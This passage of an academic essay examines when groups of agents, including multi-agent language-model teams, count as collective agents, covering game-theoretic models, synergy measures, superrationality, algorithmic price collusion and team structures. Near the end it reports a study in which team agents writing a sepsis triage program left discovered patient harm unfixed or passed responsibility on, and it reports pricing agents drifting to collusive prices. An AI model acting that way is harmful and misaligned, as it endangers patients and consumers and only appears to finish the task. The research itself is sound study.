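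In the detailed model, every citizen is a player, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium among all of them. In the simple model, each country is a single agent with the utility Aq − Bq² − DQ². The country does best when

q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q

Suppose two countries both have A/B = 1.2 and D/B = 0.1, so each chooses a pollution level of 0.5. If a tax lowers A/B to 0.96 in the first country, that country cuts its pollution to 0.39 and the second raises its own to 0.51. An observer can predict this reaction without knowing anything about individual citizens.

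A neural network learned to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The researchers tested the country model on 500 new sets of changes and compared it with a baseline that always predicted the outcome that occurs when no preferences change.

| Voting system | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
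| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves system, citizens report their preferences, payments remove any advantage in lying, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. That total has the same form as the utility in the simple model, so each country is exactly one agent by construction. The remaining error comes from the neural network's imperfect translation. Median voting is a better test because it has no built-in national utility function. Under median voting, a country behaves much like its median voter, although a tax may change who that voter is.

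Under the last system, a randomly selected citizen serves as each country's dictator. Each dictator is rational, but the country acts for a different person each time, so the same tax can have different effects. Jørgensen and colleagues take the result to show that a translation for this system is hard to learn, which is weaker than showing that none exists. A country with a permanent dictator would pass easily, since its utility would be the dictator's. A country can therefore count as a collective agent even if one member makes all its decisions.

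These models are also limited to groups that have reached an equilibrium. AI agents that are still learning may never reach one, and their behaviour can cycle in ways the models do not represent.

### Information that only the whole group carries

Another approach looks for synergy instead of starting with utilities. Synergy is information that several parts of a system carry together but none carries alone.

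Mutual information measures, in bits, how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Learning how a fair coin landed removes one bit of uncertainty. Suppose agents A and B each toss a coin to choose between a list and a dictionary, and the program runs only if they choose the same format. Neither choice alone helps predict whether the program will run, but together they determine it, so the pair carries one bit of synergistic information. If instead both agents copy the format from one settings file, either agent's choice reveals the format in the file, so the information is redundant.

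For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the total information splits into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to its task. They acknowledge that measuring this information requires choices that the theory does not settle. The information that two sources carry about a target has four unknown components, but mutual information gives only three equations, so researchers must also define one of the components. A common choice is to set the redundant component equal to the smaller of the amounts of information that each source alone carries about the target. Rival definitions rest on requirements that cannot all be met at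 once. Researchers must also decide what counts as a part of the system, what the target is and how far ahead to look. With six or more parts, the full calculation becomes intractable.

The coin-tossing agents have a full bit of synergy although they do not try to coordinate. If they agreed always to use dictionaries, the program would always run, so the outcome would have no uncertainty and the synergy would be zero. Synergy about a single outcome is therefore a poor sign of cooperation. A more informative test is whether the group's present state predicts its future in a way that the members' separate states do not.

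### The guessing game

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether ten copies of GPT-4.1 behave as a collective or only as separate agents. Each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know the group's size and never see each other's guesses. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

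Identical agents can get stuck. If the target is 137 and all ten say 13, the total is 130, but if all ten say 14, it is 140. To win, they have to say different numbers. For example, seven could say 14 and three could say 13. Groups of people can reliably solve this game by developing specialised roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents had only the game's instructions, which told them to start from the midpoint of the remaining range. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement it.

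One test compared the group's error in one round, V, with the individual guesses, X₁ to X₁₀:

I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

If this is above zero, the group's error predicts its own future better than the agents' separate guesses do, even after adding up the information from each guess. The test can miss synergy because it subtracts the same information ten times if all ten agents carry it. A second test measured how well two agents' guesses together predicted both agents' next guesses. A third measured how well three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error, and whether they predicted it better than the best pair among the three.

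Riedl combined the groups in each condition and found more synergy than expected by chance on the first two tests. Single groups gave weaker evidence. Only about 3.5% of them passed the first test at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected if no group had any synergy. On the second test, 37% of the plain groups and 44% of the persona groups passed, but only 18% of the groups whose members had thought about one another.

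The instruction to think about the others made the clearest difference on the third test. With it, three agents' guesses helped to predict the group's next error, whereas in the other two conditions they barely predicted it. Agents also differed more consistently from one another, with some regularly guessing higher than others. Riedl concludes that the prompt turned a collection of individuals into a collective. But three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than the best pair's did, so this change came from agents aligning with one another and not from synergy among three.

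The prompt did not clearly help the groups win either, since success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs common direction as well as different contributions. That fits the game, because ten agents with different habits will not reach 137 unless they also respond sensibly to the feedback "too low".

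Some results depend on how the data are processed. Riedl first sorted guesses into two categories and then repeated the second test with three. After one correction for shared trends, synergy appeared in the plain and persona groups but not in the groups told to think about the others. After a stricter correction, which compared agents with a program that halves the range each time, it appeared only in the groups told to think about the others. Riedl prefers the stricter correction, which may well be better, but a result that reverses with the choice of correction needs a new experiment to confirm it.

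Riedl also tested four other models. The small Llama 3.1 8B had success rates between 5.5% and 14%. Gemini 2.0 Flash won 60% of plain games, 75% with personas and 71% with personas and the extra instruction. Qwen3 repeatedly got stuck in its reasoning. After feedback that 8 was too low and 9 too high, it would reread the instructions to look for a number between them, without accounting for changes in the other agents' guesses. Riedl had to add a line telling it to repeat its last guess if it reconsidered more than once.

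Riedl acknowledges that the study used a single task, that information is hard to estimate from short games, and that tests on pairs miss synergy among three or more agents. Groups that win early also have less time to develop synergy, which makes it hard to connect synergy with success. The study does not attempt to show that a group does better than one agent working alone.

### Passing too easily

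Synergy can arise without any goal, as in a system of two lamps. In each round, a coin toss sets the second lamp, while a circuit lights the first if exactly one of the two was on in the round before. Neither lamp's present state alone predicts the next round, but together they predict the first lamp's next state. Riedl agrees that such structure arises in simple systems and does not imply sophisticated thought. Synergy also occurs inside a single AI system. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) applies the same kind of measure to the components of one language model. According to Riedl and Rosas, such models have the most synergy in their middle layers. So synergy cannot distinguish a group of agents from the parts of a single agent.

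The causal definition requires an agent to have a goal, but any system can meet this requirement with a constant utility function, under which every action is a best response. Excluding trivial agents does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a script switches to an arbitrary file format whenever the developer edits the tests. Because it behaves differently in different settings, it qualifies as a non-trivial agent under a constant utility. Jørgensen and colleagues recognise that a constant utility yields no real predictions, so their definition also needs to require that the utility function narrow down what the agent will do.

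In a reader's review of Kulveit's conversation, one possible condition is that the group's choice must be *uniquely* best under some utility function and some belief. This excludes utility functions that value all outcomes equally, since they make no choice uniquely best. In the review's example, two players can each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. If both toss coins, each may have a goal that explains this, but the pair has none, because no utility function makes a random mixture of outcomes better than every outcome in the mixture.

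MacDermott and colleagues offer a graded alternative, which measures how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a goal with some degree of competence than by assuming that it acts at random. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. A mouse that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19. A constant utility function scores zero because it gives no reason to expect anything but random behaviour.

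MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness is for single systems, but an observer can treat the joint choice of two Hi-Lo players as one decision among four combinations. A pair that always chooses high scores 1.39, the maximum. A pair that always chooses low scores only 0.04, because the goal of a high payoff hardly predicts that choice. If the observer may pick any utility function, however, the second pair also scores 1.39, because the observer can pick one that rewards choosing low. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any system that does not randomise looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so the observer has to look for goals in the effects of those actions.

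Markets are a harder case. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a market of buyers and sellers as a group that people might intuitively regard as a collective agent, even though its members want different things. Suppose three buyers would pay up to 9, 6 and 3 for a software licence, and three sellers would accept no less than 2, 5 and 8. At a price of 5.5, the two keenest buyers trade with the two cheapest sellers. The total gain is (9 + 6) − (2 + 5) = 8, and no other set of trades would achieve more. If the second seller's minimum rises to 7, the price has to rise above 6 and only one trade takes place, which is again the best result possible. The market responds to changes in costs just as one agent would if it wanted the largest total gain. (A similar question arises about pricing algorithms that keep prices high without any agreement.)

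One way to test whether a market is an agent is to change the situation its traders face. Suppose a seller gets the chance to hide a defect that would cost the buyer more than the seller gains. An agent that wanted the largest total gain would not hide it, but a self-interested seller might. The single-agent model of the market works only while traders cannot profit by harming one another. Similarly, a developer could test whether two coding agents are working for the whole program by giving one of them a chance to raise its own score in a way that makes the program worse.

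*Discovering Agents* describes how to find out which outcomes a system pursues for their own sake. In its example, a mouse changes its route when the floor becomes more slippery, because its position determines whether it gets the cheese. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse should stop adapting to the floor. Similarly, a developer could arrange to release the program whether or not it passes its tests. If the coding agents then stopped responding to changes in the tests, they had been trying to pass them only to get the program released.

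### Whether anyone has to think "we"

The actor and the critic do not represent themselves as a pair, and the traders in a market are often rivals. Philosophers who think collective agency requires members to see themselves as a group will therefore say that the causal definition omits an essential condition.

A behaviourist can reply that anyone worried about a network of AI agents needs to know what the network will do. A network that reliably steers events towards some goal, and finds another way when somebody blocks it, is dangerous even if no member has ever represented the goal. List and Pettit's conditions for a group agent are also functional and do not require the members to share the group's aims.

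The behaviourist can add that observing behaviour under many conditions reveals much more than observing it once. Searle's picnickers and dancers make the same movements, but only the dancers carry on when the sun comes out. If thinking "we" affects what agents would do, some change in their circumstances should reveal this. If it would never affect their behaviour, it is hard to say why it should matter to anyone dealing with them.

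In practice, nobody can test every change. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a goal that predicts behaviour well in familiar conditions may fail in new ones, and that a low score may only mean that the observer has missed the system's goal. Examining a neural network's internals might reveal its goals more reliably. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues considered such methods promising but behavioural tests more practical.

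The behaviourist's reply is convincing about whether a group is an agent. It does less to show whether the members are acting together, because the simple model replaces them with a single agent. If B crashes halfway through the repository task, the single-agent model predicts that the rest of the work will still get done. This is true of version 2 but not version 1, so the test separates the two versions correctly so far.

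But the opposite happens when A could save time by quietly replacing B's interface. A single agent in charge of the program would make the replacement, since it has nobody to consult, while a partner in Bratman's sense would ask B first. By that measure, the pair that cooperates more fully looks less like one agent. An observer can still detect the difference from behaviour, but only with a model that represents A and B separately.

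## Coordination without a shared plan

Two copies of one language model may make the same choice simply because they are copies. The pair behaves much like one agent, even if neither copy has considered what is best for the pair. Pricing programs used by rival shops can also keep prices high, as a monopolist would, without exchanging messages. In both cases, separate agents reach a common outcome, though it is far from clear that they are acting together.

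### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a Prisoner's Dilemma that he ran by letter in 1983. Twenty people each made one choice, which counted against all nineteen others. Two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. A defector who met a cooperator got $5, and the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would therefore get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter's argument for cooperating is roughly this:

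1. All the players face the same situation and rely on reason alone.
2. Reason gives everyone the same answer, just as everyone who divides 507 by 13 correctly gets 39.
3. So either everyone will cooperate or everyone will defect.
4. I get $57 in the first case and $19 in the second.

Therefore, I should cooperate.

Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason like this, count on the others to do so, count on the others to count on it, and so on. His own players were not superrational. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. One defector had felt drawn to cooperating about a third of the time, so he guessed that about a third of the players would cooperate, and calculated that defecting would then pay about three times as much. Hofstadter objects that the defector should have expected the others to make the same calculation.

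The argument works less well when players need to do different things. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people can win a prize only if exactly one of them sends a telegram. If they all reason alike, either all of them send one or nobody does. Superrational players would therefore each roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if a particular face came up. Exactly one telegram then arrives about 38% of the time. If the twenty could agree on a plan, they would name a sender and succeed every time.

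### Is a copy's choice evidence?

Few agents are certain to match. Suppose Agent A plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0 against a copy of itself. A thinks that the two will make the same choice with probability m, whichever choice A makes. A's expected payoffs are then:

cooperate: 8m + 0(1 − m) = 8m

defect: 6m + 10(1 − m) = 10 − 4m

Cooperating is better if 12m > 10, or m > 5/6. If m is 0.9, A expects 7.2 from cooperating and 6.4 from defecting. If m is 0.8, A expects 6.4 from cooperating and 6.8 from defecting, so it should defect.

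Evidential decision theory recommends this calculation because it values an act by the results the agent should expect on learning that it will perform that act. The threshold depends on what a partner does when it doesn't match A. The calculation assumes that the partner does the opposite of A, but it might instead defect by default and cooperate only when it matches A's cooperation. Defecting is then worth 6 and cooperating 8m, so the threshold is 3/4.

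Causal decision theorists think A should defect however alike the two copies are. A's choice has no effect on the copy's, so the probability p that the copy cooperates is the same whichever option A chooses. Cooperating is worth 8p and defecting is worth 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p, which is always more. The evidential calculation instead sets the probability that the copy cooperates at m when A considers cooperating and 1 − m when A considers defecting. To a causal theorist, these probabilities differ only because A's choice would be evidence about what its copy does.

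The dispute goes back to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would refuse an extra thousand in plain view. Taking the thousand makes you a thousand richer whatever is in the box, yet people who take it tend to find the box empty. David Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), points out that the best way to predict your choice would be to put a replica of you in the same situation and watch. In a prisoners' dilemma, a partner who resembles you is such a replica, so the two problems have the same structure. Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, agrees with causal theorists that you should take the thousand if the problem arises only once, but recommends refusing it if the problem recurs indefinitely.

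Hofstadter denies relying on any strange kind of causation. If you correct your answer to the division from 49 to 39, you expect to find 39 in everyone else's envelope, but you don't think your correction changed what they wrote. A causal theorist can accept all of that. The third step of the argument is only that everyone will do the same thing, which would also be true if defecting were the rational choice. To conclude that you should cooperate, Hofstadter has to assume that you have a reason to do something if doing it would be good news about what the others will do, and the causal theorist denies this.

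### Still asking "What should I do?"

An agent can accept the evidential argument without being a team reasoner. In that argument, A wants the highest score for itself and uses its own choice to predict the copy's. The argument also uses a different probability from circumspect team reasoning, where the threshold of 1/2 applies to each agent's chance of identifying with the pair.

Evidential reasoning and team reasoning can lead to different choices. Suppose A sees that its copy has already cooperated. A's choice is no longer evidence about the copy's, so an evidential reasoner defects and gets 10 instead of 8. A team reasoner that wants the highest average payoff still cooperates, because defecting would lower the average from 8 to 5. An experimenter could find out why two copies cooperate by showing one of them the other's choice.

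### Programs that compare themselves

Agents made of software can make the link between their choices causal. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines that each player submits a program that will choose for it, and that the programs can read each other's text. Both players submit this one:

"If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

The programs are identical, so both cooperate and each player gets 8. A player who submits anything else makes the other program defect, and so gets at most 6. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the choice of programs. Even a causal decision theorist can submit this program, because submitting a different one would change what the other program does.

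Cooperation that depends on identical text is fragile, since one extra comment in one program's code makes both programs defect. The method also doesn't settle which equilibrium the players should aim for, because two programs that always defect are in equilibrium too. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself against opponents trying to minimize its payoff. In Hi-Lo that amount is 2/3, so a pair of programs can stably choose low and get 1 each.

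In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) replace the full text with one number, which each agent sees and which roughly measures how different the two agents are. In their simplest example, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each developer sets a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1.

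If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose one developer lowers its agent's threshold to 0.75, hoping the agent will defect more often. The gap is now 0.25, so its own agent cooperates half the time, but the other agent cooperates only three-quarters of the time. The developer's expected payoff falls from 3 to 2.75.

Ordinary training doesn't find such equilibria easily. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, each learning the best reply to the other. In 26 runs without pretraining, the networks generally ended up defecting. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against exact copies and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff was −2.77, on a scale where mutual defection gives −5 and full cooperation gives −1.

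This method avoids the dispute about evidence and causes by taking the developers' point of view. It shows that developers can have good reason to build agents that cooperate with similar agents, but not that an agent already playing the game has good reason to cooperate.

### Language models facing themselves

Recent language models usually defect when they aren't told that their partner is similar to them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that they consistently did so in social dilemmas played once. Information about the partner can change this. Sinishaw and colleagues tested copies that knew they faced copies but had instructions to maximise their own reward. On a scale where mutual defection scores 0 and the best joint outcome scores 1, most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, a score of 0.5 would mean that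 a pair gained 2 of the 4 points available beyond mutual defection. Every copy knew about its counterparts, so the scores don't show how much of the cooperation came from that knowledge.

The gains mostly disappeared in larger groups. With two teams of two or three copies and three actions to choose from, nearly all the models did worse than the equilibrium benchmark in nearly every type of game. Because of cost, the researchers tested only smaller, open-weight models in teams.

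Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models that their partner's decision-making was anywhere from 0% to 100% similar to theirs, and ran each condition ten times. Each player scored 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 3 and the cooperator 0. An evidential reasoner should cooperate above 75% similarity if the partner makes the opposite choice whenever their decision-making doesn't match, and above 50% if the partner always defects in those cases.

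Six of the models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100% and tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker, as a causal decision theorist would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher levels, which is harder to explain. GPT-4o chose roughly at random at every level.

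The models' written reasoning fits superrationality better than team reasoning. Maximising one's own score was an important consideration in every condition, while the welfare of both players hardly came up. This is weak evidence, because the models were instructed to maximise their own points, and a model's written reasoning may not show what produced its choice.

Many of the models also trusted similarity too readily. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the similarity score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which don't predict how a partner will behave. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated the score as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. An agent that cooperates because of a meaningless score is not sensibly using its own choice as evidence of what its partner will do.

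Cooperation between models may depend less on a partner's identity than on how similarly it chooses. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. This is what one would expect if they were predicting their partner's choices, whereas loyalty to their own kind would have favoured the copy.

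An earlier experiment had more mixed results. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) had models contribute to a common fund over repeated rounds, telling some that they were playing against themselves and others that they were playing against "another AI agent". In the two-player studies, what the models were told changed contributions for five or six of nine pairings of prompts. Models instructed to serve the collective mostly contributed less when they were told they were playing themselves, and models instructed to be selfish mostly contributed more. In the first study, the differences were at most four points, and the partner was actually a different model.

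In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents consistently settle on cooperation when they plan ahead. They explain this with a theoretical agent that is uncertain about its own decision-making. As this agent deliberates, it learns what it is inclined to do, and it treats that as evidence of what partners that have behaved like it will do. The result is compatible with the finding that models defect in games played once, because the agents in this study had a history of interaction from which to infer similarity.

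### Counting the agents

If two copies of a model cooperate, there may be one agent or two, depending on what counts as the agent. It could be the trained network that both copies run. It could be each running copy, with its own instructions and record of past inputs. Or it could be the whole system, including both copies and whatever software connects them.

When two copies of a model have different tasks, each score belongs to a task, not to the model. If one copy gets 10 and the other gets 0, the model hasn't received 5. Counting the model as the agent overlooks this and makes coordination look easy, as if one agent were merely behaving consistently in two places. Sharing a model also doesn't make the copies identical. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy would need the same model at the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same instructions. Even exact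 copies would differ once they started work, since two coding agents, for example, soon read different files.

The running copy is usually the right unit for questions about joint action, since it receives observations and picks actions to complete a task. The model can still be the right unit for a developer who sets one rule for every copy, and so makes a single decision about many agents. In the game with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, the best such rule is always to cooperate, which gives every copy 8.

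The whole system counts as an agent only if it still behaves like one when conditions change. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that agents facing copies of themselves may need different notions of rationality from the usual best response. Two copies can look like a single agent when the best joint outcome requires the same action from both. When the best outcome requires different actions, a single agent would assign the roles, but the copies may both take the same one.

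### Prices that rise without an agreement

The term "algorithmic collusion" describes independent pricing programs that learn to charge prices above the competitive level. The programs' owners are rivals, and the programs don't have to be copies of one another. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the idea to around 2015.

In the best-known early demonstration, Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that set prices over many rounds. Each seller used Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates how much each action will earn and updates its estimates as it tries things out. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that the programs learned to charge prices above the competitive level. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), learners of this kind need only their own record of payoffs, and Timo Klein found the same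 result in 2021 when sellers set their prices in turn.

High prices can last because sellers punish cuts. Suppose two pricing programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each earns 8 per round if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 10 and the other earns 0. Suppose also that each program responds to a cut by charging the low price for good. A program that cuts its price gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in every later round, so cutting is profitable only if it expects less than one further round on average. Calvano and colleagues found a milder punishment, in which a cut set off a temporary price war.

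*Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes how prices can stay high without the threat of punishment. Suppose both programs charge the high price and earn 8, and each has a low estimate of 5 for the low price, left over from early in its training. Each keeps choosing the high price because it has the higher estimate, so neither program learns that undercutting its rival would earn 10. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that whether prices end up competitive depends on the algorithm's design, particularly on whether it learns what other prices would have earned.

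Simulated programs often needed long training, and competitors might have been able to exploit them, so it was doubtful how far the results applied to real markets. Language models can set prices in many settings from written instructions. In 2026, Sara Fish and colleagues reported that pricing agents built on language models also reached supracompetitive prices without instructions to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related result from 2024, in which simulated firms run by language models chose how much to produce of several goods. The firms could remember earlier rounds but could not talk to each other directly. They came to divide up the market by specialising in different goods.

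There is also evidence from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both firms in a local duopoly had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests that the interaction between the programs matters. The study doesn't show whether the programs were punishing price cuts or had become stuck at high prices. Other research, however, found that prices can rise for all sellers when only some have faster pricing technology.

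### The legal test of agreement

Competition law generally treats collusion as an agreement between firms. Two petrol stations that watch each other's signs and keep their prices equally high are normally acting within the law, although drivers pay as much as they would if the owners had made a deal. *Learning to Charge More* concludes from this that high prices set by autonomous programs that never communicate are generally lawful.

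People who agree to fix prices are still liable if they use software to do it. In the American case *Topkins*, people selling posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then programmed their pricing software to carry out the agreement. *Learning to Charge More* reports that, as of 2025, all the algorithmic pricing cases brought in US courts fitted this pattern. *Who Leads and Who Collects*, from October 2026, still treats two questions as open: whether existing law can reach programs that learn to collude by themselves, and who would be liable if no human intended the collusion.

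The legal scholar and economist Joseph Harrington has proposed judging collusion by the programs' strategies instead of their prices. Programs would count as colluding if they reward high prices and punish low ones. An authority could check by lowering one program's price and watching how the other responds. But this test would miss programs that are stuck at high prices without rewarding or punishing each other, and their customers pay the same high prices. Another proposal is a statistical audit, in which a regulator uses the data an algorithm collects to check whether it could plausibly be competing.

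### Which accounts count these cases as joint

The team reasoning criterion excludes the pricing programs, because each is trained on its own seller's profit. It also excludes copies that cooperate only because each expects to match the other. It would include copies that looked for the best combination of choices and then did their part, so one pair of copies can meet the criterion while another pair with an identical record of play does not.

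Bratman's conditions also exclude both cases, because they require each agent to have a stake in the success of the other's plan. A pricing program that punishes price cuts responds to its rival, but two soldiers fighting each other respond to each other too. The program has no stake in the success of its rival's plan, since it would earn more if it cut its own price and the rival failed to notice. A copy that would defect if it saw its partner cooperate has no such stake either.

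For Gilbert, there is no joint commitment here because no one has openly expressed readiness to enter one. A seller whose program cuts its price wrongs no rival, and although the rival may retaliate, it has no standing to complain. The poster sellers did have a joint commitment, and on Gilbert's view they owed it to one another to keep prices up even though the agreement was illegal. The law's distinction between agreement and parallel conduct is therefore close to hers. Tennenholtz's players are a borderline case. Each player's program is an open offer to cooperate if the other makes the same offer, but the players submit their programs separately, and either can submit a different one without the other's consent.

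A behavioural test is the most likely to count the sellers as one agent, since a model that treats them as a single monopolist may predict their prices well. That model could fail if costs changed. Suppose both sellers offer the same product, and one seller's production costs rise sharply. A monopolist that owned both businesses would move all the sales to the one with lower costs. Two programs that each pursue their own seller's profit would not do this, because the seller with higher costs would earn nothing.

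## Teams of language-model agents judged by these accounts

Rival pricing programs have no shared plan because nobody gives them one, but developers can give a team of language-model agents a plan, a common goal and a way to exchange messages. They commonly do so in one of three ways. A fourth kind of team forms when agents that serve different people meet.

### Who shares what

A team may have a coordinator, an agent that divides the task and assigns the parts. Anthropic's Research feature, for example, has one agent that plans an investigation and creates others to search for information in parallel. In the repository case, a coordinator might assign the database layer to Agent A and the interface to Agent B. Only the coordinator would have access to the whole plan or be able to change it. A and B would have their own subtasks and perhaps access to each other's files, but they might be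 unable to message each other.

In a group chat, every agent can read and post messages. A and B would both see the request for the whole program and could agree on a design. Either could propose a change later, but if they haven't settled who decides and the proposal gets no answer, it would be unclear whether the plan has changed. The chat is also a shared memory, as long as the agents read it.

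Agents can also work through shared files without exchanging messages. If one agent changes a function, another may notice and adapt its own code. If one of the files contains a plan, such as a list of tasks, anyone with permission to edit the file can change the plan, and the other agents will find out only if they open the file again.

Finally, A and B may work for different developers and meet because both developers use the same repository. The agents then share a resource but no overall goal. Each developer can change their own agent's goal, but there may be no common plan to change. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that real-world interactions between agents will increase soon, as agents take on more tasks in shared codebases and markets.

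### The accounts applied

The table shows how each arrangement fares under five of the accounts, assuming that the agents follow their instructions and that those instructions contain nothing about teamwork beyond what the arrangement needs.

| | Coordinator and workers | Group chat | Shared files | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Team reasoning** | Not by the workers: only the coordinator asks what the group should do | Possible: everyone can see the whole problem | Not needed: each agent can just adapt to the files | No: each agent asks what its own user needs |
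| **Shared intention** | Doubtful: workers may intend only their subtasks | Possible: they can openly agree on a common result | Doubtful: an agent may not know that the others exist | Only for a common end, such as a group booking |
| **Duty to report** | Only if the coordinator's instructions include one | Not automatic: having a channel doesn't commit anyone to using it | No: others can see a change, but nobody has to announce it | No: each agent answers to its own user |
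| **Shared plan** | Partly: there is a recipe, but workers may not be committed to the whole | Yes, if they also settle who makes the missing decisions | Only if a file contains the plan and everyone treats it as binding | Only if the agents negotiate one |
| **Collective agent by behaviour** | Likely, if the coordinator can reassign failed work | Depends on whether agents act on what they read | Possible, even if no agent thinks "we" | Unlikely where the users' aims conflict |

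A developer can change many of these entries with a few sentences of instructions. For instance, the workers under a coordinator would come close to having a shared plan if each also intended that the whole program work and accepted the coordinator's decisions as the group's.

Workers with a coordinator also don't need to reason as a team. In Hi-Lo, the coordinator can tell both players to choose high. The team may then behave much like a single agent, as a country with a permanent dictator does. But the workers have no particular reason to do anything the coordinator fails to assign, such as testing the finished program.

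### When nobody checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same Claude model. One copy, the manager, split the job into eight modules, and each of the other eight copies wrote one. The coders shared a workspace but could not message one another.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The test set had 28 cases among 100 patients, so no program could meet both requirements. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The budget covers treatment for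 at most 14 people, or half the cases.

Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than that of a single Mythos Preview agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't infer how safe a team will be from tests of one agent or from the team's record on another task.

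Catching fewer cases also reduces spending, but the transcripts suggest that these teams didn't jointly decide to put the budget first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, seen that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents tested the program less often than single agents did, discovered the harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they discovered it. Some agents ignored the problem, argued that it didn't need fixing, or said that somebody else should fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to do less about an emergency when others are present.

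Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Statistically adjusting for testing, discovering and fixing reduced the gap to 4 points, so these three behaviours account for about 84% of it. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not control which runs included a test. More cautious agents may have both tested more and written safer code. In the news job, the same calculation explained only 16% of the gap.

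The remedies also help show what was missing. In the sepsis job, naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to edit any file, raised the average score by 26 points. Having the manager write a safety specification for all the coders raised it by 15 points, but hardly any of this gain came from more testing or fixing. The specification probably made each coder more cautious within its own module. Doing both raised the score by 32 points and was the only remedy that worked reliably across models. In the news job, the lead alone added less than 2 points and the combination about 8, compared with a gap of 12.

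Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the whole system's safety. A group chat raised the sepsis score of Mythos Preview teams by 54 points but did not raise the scores of Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 teams. Messages can also mislead agents. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (Das and Roy, 2026) found that agents gave the same evidence more weight when it came from a high-status source, especially when the evidence was weak or wrong. A safety lead's mistake might therefore do more damage than an ordinary member's.

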